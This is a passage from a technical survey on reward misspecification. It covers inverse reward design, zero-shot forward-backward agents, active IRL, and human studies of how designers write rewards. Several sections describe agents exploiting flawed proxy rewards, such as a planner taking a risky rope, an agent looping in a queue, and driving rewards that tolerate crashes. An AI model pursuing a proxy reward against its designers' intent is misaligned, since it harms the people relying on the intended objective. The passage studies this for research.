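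### Treating the written reward as evidence

In all of these failures, the agent treats its proxy as the true reward. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the agent should instead treat the proxy as evidence about the true reward. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a given proxy the higher the true reward of the behaviour it produces in the environments the designer had in mind.

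Suppose rewards are weighted sums of features. The robot first works out what behaviour the proxy weights $\tilde w$ would produce in the training environment $\tilde M$, and records the expected feature totals $\tilde\phi$. The probability that the true weights are $w$ is then

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

where $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at choosing proxies and $P(w)$ is the robot's prior belief. The term $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential for every proxy that the designer could have written. Without it, the robot would favour rewards that give high scores to everything.

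At the river, suppose the designer wrote a fall penalty of 1 with dry weather in mind. The robot considers penalties of 1, 10, 50 and 100 equally likely beforehand and assumes that the designer chose from the same four numbers. In dry weather, the first three lead to the bridge and the last leads to the road. With $\beta = 1$ and a robot that plans optimally, the results are:

| Possible true penalty | Probability after reading the proxy | Icy bridge, compared with dry bridge | Road, compared with dry bridge |
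|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | −2.75 | −3.06 |
| 10 | 31% | −5 | −2.61 |
| 50 | 27% | −15 | −0.61 |
| 100 | 10% | −27.5 | 1.89 |

The true penalty of 10 is now almost as probable as the 1 that the designer wrote, because both give the same behaviour in dry weather. Planning with the average of the possible rewards would be enough to choose the road here, but it ignores how uncertain the robot is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore choose the plan with the best worst case. On ice, the worst case is −27.5 for the bridge and −3.06 for the road, so the robot takes the road.

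The robot measures each plan against the behaviour in the training environment, so the dry bridge scores 0 under every candidate reward. If it used raw returns instead, its worst case in dry weather would be 3.5 for the bridge and 5.39 for the road, and it would abandon the route the designer had tested. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this reference point worked best of the three they tried, though they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

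"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on grid maps called Lavaland. A simulated designer wrote a reward for reaching a target on training maps that were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also had 5% lava, which the designer had never considered. In one version, the robot had a feature for lava but no reliable weight for it. In another, two sensors gave matching readings on all the familiar terrain, but only one of them registered lava as the target. In the hardest versions, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 numbers describing each square.

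Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that followed the proxy reward literally. Both did worse when the reward was based on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The experiment shows that the inference can work when its assumptions hold, but no people took part and the method assumes a simple pattern of errors, so it does not test how real designers make mistakes.

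$\tilde Z(w)$ is hard to compute because each term requires solving a planning problem, and with ten possible weights for each of 50 features there are $10^{50}$ proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the sum with a sample of proxies. Alternatively, the robot can run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if the designer had given $\beta$ demonstrations with feature totals $\tilde\phi$. This treats a written reward as no more informative than demonstrations in the environment it was written for. Planning is also difficult, because finding the best worst case over a whole trajectory is no longer an ordinary MDP. Taking the worst case separately at each step is simpler and was more robust in their tests, but more cautious.

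A cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even when it is good, such as the giant pot of gold in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Caution also offers no protection if none of the rewards the robot considers resembles the true one. The researchers expect that asking the designer further questions will be essential, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops a method for choosing those questions.

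### Copying instead of optimising

A cloned policy has no reward to exploit. On ice, a clone of the dry-weather traveller still does no better than the planner with the wrong penalty, since both take the bridge. They differ when new options become available. Suppose someone hangs a rope over the icy river that saves the effort of a move and holds 62% of the time. Its proxy value is $6.2 - 0.38 = 5.82$, higher than the bridge's 5.7, so the planner uses it, although its true value is only 2.4. The clone does not search, so it still takes the bridge. More options or a better search can only raise the planner's proxy return, but they may lower its true return.

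The clone makes other errors. It may copy actions inaccurately, repeat the demonstrator's mistakes or reach situations that no demonstration covered. It would also ignore a rope that was actually better than the bridge. Marklund and colleagues note that very capable AI is promising because it could do things people do not know how to do, which is possible if it is rewarded for outcomes but not if it imitates people.

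As a compromise, Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it. This guards against errors that show up in the validation environment. But if an agent later replans from the same reward under new dynamics, nobody has validated the resulting policy. The developer then has to either validate the new policy or give up replanning, which is what made the reward attractive.

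## Controlled experiments: reusing rewards and models in new tasks and environments

To test whether a learned reward carries over, researchers can write a true reward, train a simulated expert on it, and show the learner only the expert's behaviour. They then use the true reward to score the learner in a changed environment. In a companion test, they keep the environment fixed and give the agent a new reward after training.

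### State-only rewards in changed environments

Adversarial methods learn from demonstrations by training two neural networks against each other. One, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's. The other, the agent's policy, learns to choose steps that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) leaves no reusable reward, because once the agent behaves like the expert, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 for every step.

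Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the discriminator a form that leaves a reward behind:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes the action. If $f$ could be any function of the state and action, training would ideally end with $f = \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$, the expert's advantages, which at the river still favour the bridge on ice. Splitting $f$ in two avoids this. The function $h$ absorbs the potential shaping, and $g$ depends on the state alone. If the true reward also depends only on the state and every action has a certain outcome, then at the optimum $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant and $h$ equals the optimal value function up to a constant. A developer can then discard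 $h$ and plan with $g$ elsewhere.

In small random environments with 16 states and four actions, the method recovered the true reward. Fu and colleagues then changed the dynamics of larger control tasks, moving the barrier in a maze and disabling some legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". Agents retrained on the state-only reward behaved optimally or nearly so. Rewards that could depend on the action failed, in several cases because they encouraged the expert's old moves. The policies GAIL copied from the expert also failed. When the dynamics stayed the same, GAIL did about as well as the new method.

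Fu and colleagues' further claim that only a state-only reward can carry over to all dynamics is too strong. The river reward with shaping on each transition depends on the next state, yet it gives the right choice on ice. The reward in their example fails to carry over because it folds the shaping into a number for each state and action.

### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

Demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments can replace the state-only assumption. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) lets the learner choose the environment for each demonstration. This suits a robotics laboratory, which can easily change an object's friction or mass but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

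For each available environment $P$, the learner computes a matrix $H_P$ that measures how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to a small change in each part of the reward. If behaviour would not respond to some change, no number of demonstrations in $P$ can reveal it. Let $H_k$ be the sum of these matrices over the first $k$ demonstrations. The learner then looks for the environment with the largest information gain,

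$$g_k(P) = \big\lVert H_k^{-1/2}\, H_P\, H_k^{-1/2} \big\rVert$$

which is high when $P$ reveals a lot about parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

Suppose the learner at the river knows everything except the rewards for arriving by the bridge and for falling in, and has watched the traveller on many dry days. Another dry day would add almost no information. A day with half the planks missing is very different from a dry day, but the traveller then takes the road 99.8% of the time and would do much the same under a wide range of penalties. An icy day gives about 14 times as much new information as a day with missing planks, and twice as much as a wet day, because the penalty matters more on ice than in the wet and the traveller still takes the bridge often enough for the frequency of each choice to be informative.

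The matrices depend on the reward that the learner is trying to find. Villin and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up phase that cycles through all the environments, and choose environments by information gain only once the reward estimate is reliable. They prove that the largest loss in any available environment then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. In an environment outside the set, some loss can remain no matter how many demonstrations the learner collects, because the best plan there may depend on a part of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

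The main experiment used sets of ten random environments with 20 states and five actions. Villin and colleagues built four kinds of set:

- equivalent environments, where a reward learned in one works perfectly in the others;
- similar environments, where rewards carry over consistently well;
- uniformly diverse environments, where they carry over poorly between any two;
- arbitrarily diverse environments, where some pairs are close and others far apart.

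With equivalent environments, every method did about equally well, including plain imitation. As the environments became more diverse, methods that learned from only one of them increasingly stalled. After 100 demonstrations, the worst losses over 1,000 new environments were as follows (multiplied by 100, so lower is better):

| What the agent learned | Source of demonstrations | Uniformly diverse set | Arbitrarily diverse set |
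|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | chosen by information gain from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward | warm-up, then chosen by information gain | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Reward | all environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward | one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One policy, trained to be robust | several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| One policy, by behavioural cloning | one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

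A reward learned in one environment did worse than a cloned policy in both columns, so inferring a reward did not by itself make the agent more adaptable. In the uniformly diverse set, variety in the demonstrations mattered more than whether the agent learned a reward or a policy. With varied demonstrations, learning a reward led to a lower loss than cloning a policy (3.15 against 4.91). In the arbitrarily diverse set, rotation was barely better than cloning from one environment, and a clear improvement required choosing the environments well.

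A second experiment used 100 mazes, each with 49 squares and three goals. Choosing by information gain from the start, without a warm-up, took 20 demonstrations to do as well as rotation did with 100, but the guarantees do not cover this variant. The two-phase method caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues cannot compute the warm-up length that their theory requires, so they set it to a third of the budget, which was probably too long.

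The learner often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. A simulated expert with nothing to gain wanders evenly over the open squares, which shows that they all have the same reward. A person might instead stop moving or ask to leave, and the learner would misread either response.

The method has so far worked only in environments small enough for exact planning, with rewards that are weighted sums of known features. In these experiments, each state and action had its own feature, so nothing the expert cared about could be missing. The learner also knew how noisy the expert was. If it assumes the wrong noise level, the guarantees include an extra error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal.

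### Forward-backward representations

When the reward changes but the dynamics stay the same, an agent can reuse its predictions about where each policy leads. Successor features allow this, but someone has to choose the features. Forward-backward representations, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, learn these features from data without rewards.

The starting point is the successor measure $M^\pi(s,a,s')$, the expected discounted number of future visits to $s'$ after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. With 1,000 states and four actions, it has four million entries for a single policy. The method compresses them into

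$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\, \rho(s')$$

where $\rho(s')$ is the share of the data in state $s'$. The forward vector $F$ summarises where the agent will go, and the backward vector $B$ describes the state it may reach. If each vector has $d = 50$ numbers, they need 250,000 numbers for one policy instead of four million. The vector $z$, also of length $d$, serves as a label for both a task and the policy for that task.

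Training and use take four steps:

1. Collect transitions from the environment, without rewards.
2. Draw many vectors $z$. For each one, let the policy $\pi_z$ choose the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$, and train $F$ and $B$ to predict where that policy goes. The training uses a Bellman equation for visits, which counts the arrival in the next state and adds the discounted visits from there.
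3. When someone supplies a reward $r$, compute $z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}[r(s)B(s)]$, the average of $B$ over the data with each state weighted by its reward.
4. In every state, take the action with the highest $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$.

This works because the reward enters the action values only through $z_r$:

$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\, r(s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top \sum_{s'} \rho(s')\,B(s')\,r(s') = F(s,a,z)^\top z_r$$

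The policy labelled $z_r$ already maximises the right-hand side, so it takes the best action according to its own action values. This is the Bellman condition for an optimal policy. If the compression were exact, the agent could act optimally for any reward without further search or training.

With a finite $d$, the guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the components of $B$. Two rewards with the same $z_r$ produce the same behaviour, even if a person would consider them very different.

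### How close zero-shot agents come

*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) compared forward-backward agents with ten kinds of successor features on 13 simulated control tasks. Every method learned from fixed datasets that exploring agents had collected without rewards. The baseline for each task was a separate agent trained on the same data with that task's rewards added. Given a good dataset, the forward-backward agents reached 85% of the baseline's performance on average, with no training or planning for the individual tasks.

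Successor features worked well with one choice of features, based on a mathematical description of how states connect. With most other choices, including features from networks trained to compress or predict states, the results varied a lot between tests. Evidently, a network can learn to predict the next state well without learning features that people can use to express new rewards.

Di Ventura and colleagues trace the errors of zero-shot agents to three sources: representing the reward, approximating the long-run predictions, and inferring the policy. Errors in representing the reward are the most relevant to human objectives, because people often care about rare events. If falls make up one in 10,000 recorded states and the user conveys the reward by labelling 1,000 random states, there is a 90% chance that the sample contains no fall. Even a very large penalty for falling then does not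 affect $z_r$. Writing the reward as an explicit function avoids this sampling problem, but the penalty still has an effect only if $B$ distinguishes falls from other states.

Poor data makes the long-run predictions unreliable. In experiments by Jeen, forward-backward agents assigned higher values to actions as the dataset got smaller and less varied, although their returns were low. When Jeen removed every leftward move from a maze dataset, the agent overestimated the value of the missing moves and failed to reach either of two goals. A version that lowers the value of actions absent from the data reached both. Jeen also had weak agents practice in the environment, but after 250,000 further steps, none of the methods was consistently better than at the start.

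The choice of training tasks matters too. Most methods draw $z$ at random, but Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, show that few random tasks distinguish good behaviour from bad. A robot's body and surroundings limit what it can do, so its possible behaviours differ along only a few of the $d$ directions. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ are the variances of the policies' feature totals along the main directions, the average variance in return between policies on a random task of unit length is

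$$\frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \lambda_i$$

If the variances add up to 1, this average is 0.1 for $d = 10$ but only 0.01 for $d = 100$, and training noise can easily hide a difference that small. Bendib and colleagues instead take short stretches of recorded behaviour and use the direction of each stretch's feature totals as a training task. This improved zero-shot performance by 20% on average across several methods and environments. The gain is relative to earlier zero-shot methods, so it cannot be added to Touati and colleagues' 85%. The gain also depends on the new task resembling something in the data, a condition Bendib and colleagues consider typical of the usual benchmarks.

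Even if training has produced a good policy for a task, the formula for $z_r$ may not find it. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) treats $z_r$ as a first guess and improves it by gradient ascent. The method estimates a candidate policy's return by reweighting the recorded data according to how much more or less often that policy would visit each state and action. The forward and backward vectors already supply these weights, so the networks need no further training. Penalties keep the search close to the first guess and to the data. The method improved results on control benchmarks, long-horizon tasks and motion tracking with a simulated humanoid. It is slower than plain retrieval because the agent runs an optimisation for every new reward.

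### Robots and built-in preferences

Collecting varied data for physical robots is itself a problem. According to *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Armengol Urpí et al., 2026), earlier deployments of zero-shot agents were on humanoids, for which researchers have large collections of recorded human movement. Hu and colleagues had no such recordings for their four-legged robot, so the agent had to gather its own data in simulation. When it explored by following random task vectors, the data lacked variety and the robot dragged its feet.

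They added a second reward for natural movement, which largely stopped the dragging. But standing still also counted as natural, so the agent explored even less. To fix this, they sent it towards the states it had visited least. The resulting policies performed better on a range of simulated tasks than those from other exploration strategies, and ran on the real robot without further training.

The reward for natural movement remains part of every policy. During training, the agent maximises

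$$F(s,a,z)^\top z + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\, Q_{\text{reg}}(s,a)$$

where $Q_{\text{reg}}$ is the value of moving naturally and $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$ is its weight. Whoever later supplies a reward controls only $z$. This is useful if every user wants smooth walking, but the robot will resist a task that requires an awkward gait, and nothing in the user's reward explains why.

An agent that needs to handle only variations on one objective can learn from much less varied experience. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) record each component of the reward, such as progress or energy use, at every step. The agent collects experience for its main task, but about half of its training updates use rewards with different weights, each between a quarter and four times the original. On 23 control tasks, this improved performance on the original reward by about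 10%. Users could also change the agent's behaviour afterwards by changing the weights, without retraining it. When the agent also explored under several rewards, it became easier to adjust but worse at its main task.

### Changing the reward and the dynamics together

A forward-backward agent trained at the river in dry weather can take account of a higher penalty for falling, but it still predicts falls at the dry-weather rate when the bridge is icy. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, extend successor features to new dynamics. They assume that every environment's transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known components, just as rewards are a weighted sum of features. On the river, the components are "the bridge holds" and "the bridge breaks", with weights of 0.95 and 0.05 in dry weather. The action value is then

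$$Q(s,a) = p^\top\, \tau(s,a,z,q)\; w$$

where $w$ contains the new reward weights and $p$ the new dynamics weights. The matrix $\tau$ stores predictions for a policy that is optimal under the reward weights $z$ and dynamics weights $q$.

The prediction uses the new dynamics only for the next step, then follows the old dynamics $q$. This is enough at the icy river because the danger comes at the first step, so the bridge's value drops to 3 and the agent takes the road. If there were a second icy bridge further along the road, the agent would still expect it to be dry. The bound on the resulting loss grows quickly as the discount factor $\gamma$ increases. At $\gamma = 0.9$, one of its terms multiplies the mismatch in dynamics by 1,800 before accounting for the size of the rewards.

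Nikulski and colleagues tested the method on a grid of three by four squares with one good exit, one bad exit and a cost for every step. The agent sometimes slipped sideways. They trained it on four combinations of step cost and slipperiness and tested it on 620 combinations, nearly all of them within the range seen in training:

| Method | Varied in training | Average error in action values | Share of states with the right action |
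|---|---|---|---|
| Robust successor features | both | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| Same method | dynamics only | 0.263 | 91.3% |
| Same method | reward only | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Ordinary universal successor features | both | 0.131 | 86.7% |

Ordinary successor features were trained in the same four environments as the full method but could not represent the dynamics, and they performed as if slipperiness were always near its average. The agent trained only on changes in dynamics had the largest value errors but ranked second in choosing actions, because value errors matter only when they change which action looks best. The share of correct actions does not show how harmful the mistakes were, since a wrong move beside the bad exit is worse than one elsewhere. Nikulski and colleagues also gave the agent the exact weights for each test environment. Only the tests with the lowest step cost, 5% of the total,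 lay outside the training range, so the experiment provides little evidence about more extreme conditions.

An agent with a learned world model, a network that predicts the next state, can handle both kinds of change by replanning, but replanning takes more computation. A controller that compares 500 action sequences of 20 steps each makes 10,000 predictions per decision, while a forward-backward agent evaluates its policy network once. Touati and colleagues did not include a planner in their main comparison, so the 85% figure does not show whether planning with a model learned from the same data would have come closer to the performance of the agents trained for each task.

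### Simulated rewards and human objectives

Hiding a known reward lets researchers measure exactly how much an agent loses, but it limits the experiments to objectives that somebody could write down. The benchmark tasks mostly concern speeds, positions and postures, which a simulator can measure without error. Success on them is evidence that an agent can reuse a reward, but not that a reward can capture what someone means by a tidy kitchen or considerate driving.

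Average scores can also hide the failures that people care about most. One agent might score 85% because it always runs a little too slowly, and another because it usually runs perfectly but sometimes crashes. If the simulated reward gives crashes no extra penalty, both agents get the same score.

Zero-shot tests also assume that the agent knows the new reward exactly. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) points out that this excludes uncertainty about the reward and learning more about it while acting. An uncertain agent can only plan for the average of the possible rewards. This happens automatically with forward-backward representations, because $z_r$ is linear in the reward, so the average reward has the average $z_r$.

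Suppose a person wants a robot at either the desk or the door, and the robot assigns each a probability of one half. The right place earns 1 per step, the wrong one −1, and a corner of the room 0.1 in either case. The desk and the door are each worth 0 on average, so the robot goes to the corner and stays there. Asking the person would take one step and let it earn 1 at every step after that. Agents in these benchmarks have nobody to ask, so even a perfect score would not show that they can judge when to ask what someone wants.

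## Studies of people: how well humans put objectives into rewards

The simulated experiments began with a reward that was correct by definition. Outside a simulator, a person has to supply the reward, either by writing down numbers or by judging what an agent does.

### Experts writing a reward for a small task

Designers usually write a reward, train an agent on it, watch the result and adjust the reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 22 of whom had designed their latest reward this way. They then watched 30 people do it: 17 doctoral students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and a postdoctoral researcher, from four US research universities. All had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course on it.

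The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a grid of 16 or 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, in which it is not hungry. Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

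| Reward | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry only | Thirsty only | Neither | Best plan under this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score itself | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | correct in every layout |
| Participant 23 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | correct only if food and water are close |
| Participant 25 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 | drink for ever |

The score would have worked as a reward with every available algorithm, but 29 of the 30 participants added their own incentives. In 16 cases the submitted reward failed to express the task, because an agent that optimised it perfectly would score below the maximum in at least one layout. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were correct, compared with only 14 when they were in opposite corners.

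A rough calculation shows that participant 23's reward could pass a test in one layout and fail in another. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.5 per step. At the food it earns 1 per step, but only for about ten steps before it gets thirsty and has to walk back at −0.05 per step. Compared with staying at the water, the meal gains about 5 and each step back loses 0.55. If the walk takes three steps, the trip is worthwhile. If it takes nine, the walk back cancels the gain, and about six times in ten the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food, so its best plan is to stay at the water and go hungry.

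Most participants (83%) chose rewards by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Participant 25 reasoned that not being thirsty is better than not being hungry. Drinking is useful only because it lets the agent eat, and the score does not count thirst itself, so the participant had in effect included part of a state's value in its reward.

Many participants also tuned their reward to one algorithm. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was right at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had discarded a reward that did better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. Participant 20 discarded a reward that gave one algorithm about 138,000 steps without hunger during training, and submitted one that gave it about 1,000. The criterion for "better" was lenient, however,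 since a difference of 20,000 steps out of a possible million was enough.

In a separate computation, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards for the same task. Changing the discount factor or the learning rate changed the ranking almost completely, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order. The rankings are based on scores during training, so they reflect how fast an agent learns from a reward as well as whether the reward expresses the task.

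Participants in the study could win \$10 if their trained agent was among the ten best, which gave them a reason to write rewards that speed up learning as well as define the task. The results are therefore stronger evidence about designers who want one reward to do both than about how well people can state a goal. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one to define the task and one to help the algorithm learn. Real designers usually have more than an hour, but they also have more objectives to weigh and often no known score to check against.

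### Crash rates in published driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined rewards that researchers had published after much longer work. They devised eight sanity checks and applied them to 19 papers on self-driving cars, ten of them in detail. Three of the checks look for loopholes, missing outcomes and outcomes counted twice. The other five gave these results:

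| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a style of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane? | 13 of 19 clearly do |
| Does a parked car score higher than one that crashes halfway? | no in 7 of 9 |
| Does the reward demand safer driving than that of a drunk US teenager? | no in 9 of 9 |
| Did the designers tune the reward by trial and error? | yes in all 8 cases where they described their process |
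| Does the paper fully describe the problem the agent has to solve? | 1 of 10 does |

One reward gave a point for each metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 for a total wreck. A car that crashed after 500 metres scored 501, and a parked car scored 0.

The third check finds the break-even gamble that the continuity axiom requires. In one paper a car has to cross an intersection. It gets 1 for crossing, −10 for a crash and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A crossing that takes four seconds is worth 0.8, a crash halfway −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit −1. If $p$ is the chance of success at which driving and waiting are equally good, then

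$$-1 = 0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835$$

This is about five successful crossings per crash. Each crossing covers about 20 metres and the crash happens halfway through another, so the car drives $(5.06 + 0.5) \times 20 \approx 110$ metres per crash. Under this reward, any car that crashes less than once every 110 metres should drive rather than wait.

Under the most cautious of the nine rewards, a crash about every kilometre is acceptable, which is 2,000 times the rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. Requiring even those drivers' level of safety at the intersection would take a crash penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10. The comparison is somewhat unfair because crossing an intersection is more dangerous per metre than most driving, but that can hardly account for a factor of 18,000.

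Designers may want a small crash penalty because an agent early in training crashes so often that, with a realistic penalty, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the true reward should not depend on the learner's skill. A designer could keep the realistic penalty in the task's definition, start training with a smaller one and raise it as the agent improves. All these rewards were for research, and one was for a racing game, so none put a dangerous car on the road. But they show that experts can publish a reward without noticing which trade-offs it contains.

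Some of the difficulty lies in the objectives themselves. Suppose a designer scores a taxi by the share of each route it covers. A taxi that always stops halfway then scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second taxi, but the value of a partial trip depends on what the passenger planned to do at the destination.

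### What people express when they judge behaviour

Judging an agent's behaviour seems easier than choosing reward values, but the judgements may not be rewards. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan and colleagues found that the numerical feedback people give depends on the agent's current policy. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes their test, in which people watched agents follow good, average or bad policies. A trainer may praise a clumsy step in the right direction, then criticise the same step once the agent can do better. A Markov reward on the environment's states cannot reproduce this pattern, because it gives the same step the same number every time.

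MacGlashan and colleagues therefore treat feedback as an estimate of the advantage under the agent's current policy $\pi$, which is how much better the action is than what the agent usually does:

$$f(s,a) \approx Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

Their algorithm, COACH, uses this number to adjust the policy and converges to a local optimum. They used it to teach a small wheeled robot several behaviours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended it to agents that learn from raw images in Minecraft. Training produces a policy, however, so the agent has no reward to replan with when its environment changes.

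Comparisons between short clips raise a similar problem. The usual model, which Christiano and colleagues used, assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), by Knox and other colleagues, proposed that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, meaning that its actions were closer to the best available. The regret model keeps the formula of Christiano and colleagues but puts negative regret in place of each clip's summed reward:

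$$P_{\text{regret}}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp(-\mathrm{regret}(\sigma^1))}{\exp(-\mathrm{regret}(\sigma^1)) + \exp(-\mathrm{regret}(\sigma^2))}$$

If every action has a certain outcome and there is no discounting, the regret of a clip that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_T$ is

$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{\sigma} r + V^*(s_T)\Big)$$

Suppose every step has a reward of −1 and an agent starts five steps from its goal. In the first clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people choose at random. The second clip leaves the agent seven steps from the goal, so its regret is $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$, while the first clip's regret is 0. The regret model predicts that people choose the first clip 98% of the time.

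Knox and his colleagues collected human preferences on a deterministic task, and the regret model fitted them better. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), it also led to learned rewards closer to what people wanted. This evidence comes from one task. To judge by regret, raters must know roughly what the best action would have been, and in harder tasks they often won't know this.

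If people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed rewards, the learner mistakes optimal advantages for rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this error. An agent with exact advantages still behaves optimally in the same environment, but agents trained on approximate ones did poorly in a set of episodic tasks. If the dynamics change, even exact advantages can lead an agent to act badly, as the dry-weather advantages did on the icy river.

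### When a means becomes an end

Mixing reward and value does the most harm when an agent is rewarded for being in a promising state. Raters can cause this if they judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state. In the street, queue and counter example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, this mixture kept the agent in the queue forever.

A much weaker mixture can have the same effect. Let the learned reward be

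$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V^*$$

where $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. The true rewards of the street, queue and counter are 0, −1 and 10, and their values are 0, 7.5 and 9.25. The learned reward for queueing is therefore $-1 + 8.5\beta$. Going round the whole cycle takes 12 steps on average and earns about $0.75 + 0.65\beta$ per step. Staying in the queue looks better once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.22. If the counter pays 100 and a queue is ten times harder to find, the threshold drops to about 0.02.

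Below the threshold, the error doesn't affect the agent's behaviour until the environment changes. With $\beta = 0.2$, the learned reward is 0.7 per step for queueing and 0.88 for the full cycle, so the agent correctly follows the cycle. If the counter then closes permanently, an agent with the true reward would replan and stay in the street, earning 0. An agent with the learned reward still gets 0.7 per step for queueing, so it joins the queue and earns a true reward of −1 per step. An accurate model of the new situation does not help, because the learned reward for queueing still includes the value of the counter when it was open.

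The paper contains no new human data. Its closest evidence comes from an earlier experiment in which agents learned Atari games from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward rose as the agent climbed, and the agent stayed on the top rung. This fits the theory, but a network that was inaccurate near the ladder could have produced the same behaviour. Participant 25's reward is a clearer case because the number for not being thirsty is visible, the participant explained it, and the agent's best plan is to stay at the water.

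### Remedies and their tests

One remedy is to change what the learner assumes about people. Contrastive preference learning assumes the regret model and trains a policy directly from comparisons, but like COACH, it does not produce a reward that can be used for replanning. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* instead tries to get people to judge clips the way the algorithm assumes they do.

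Other methods help designers find errors before an agent acts on them. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets people write a separate reward for each environment and infers a common one. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), by He and Dragan, looks for environments in which the current reward may fail and shows them to the designer. In tests, this worked better than choosing environments at random or by apparent difficulty. One useful environment, a nearly empty road with two other cars, looked easy but made the simulated vehicle crash. The designers were also simulated, so real designers might overlook what an environment was meant to reveal.

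A designer can also check a reward against someone's stated preferences. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures how well the reward and the preferences agree on which distributions of trajectories are better, and warns that the measure misleads if the stated preferences are not the person's real ones. The participants whose rewards were right only in easy layouts give some support to inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of the designer's objective. But inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the environments they have in mind, and most of these participants were rating states instead. Booth and colleagues propose building such systematic errors into the inference.

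Language models can now write the reward code, but this does not remove the problem. *RDA* (2026) gives the example of a humanoid robot that had to push a package. With rewards written by people and with rewards from Eureka, an automated system, the robot completed the task but kicked or threw the package. RDA splits a task into parts, finds the part that went wrong and revises the reward, using a model that can interpret images.

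Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, set out a full procedure for people without expertise, in three steps:

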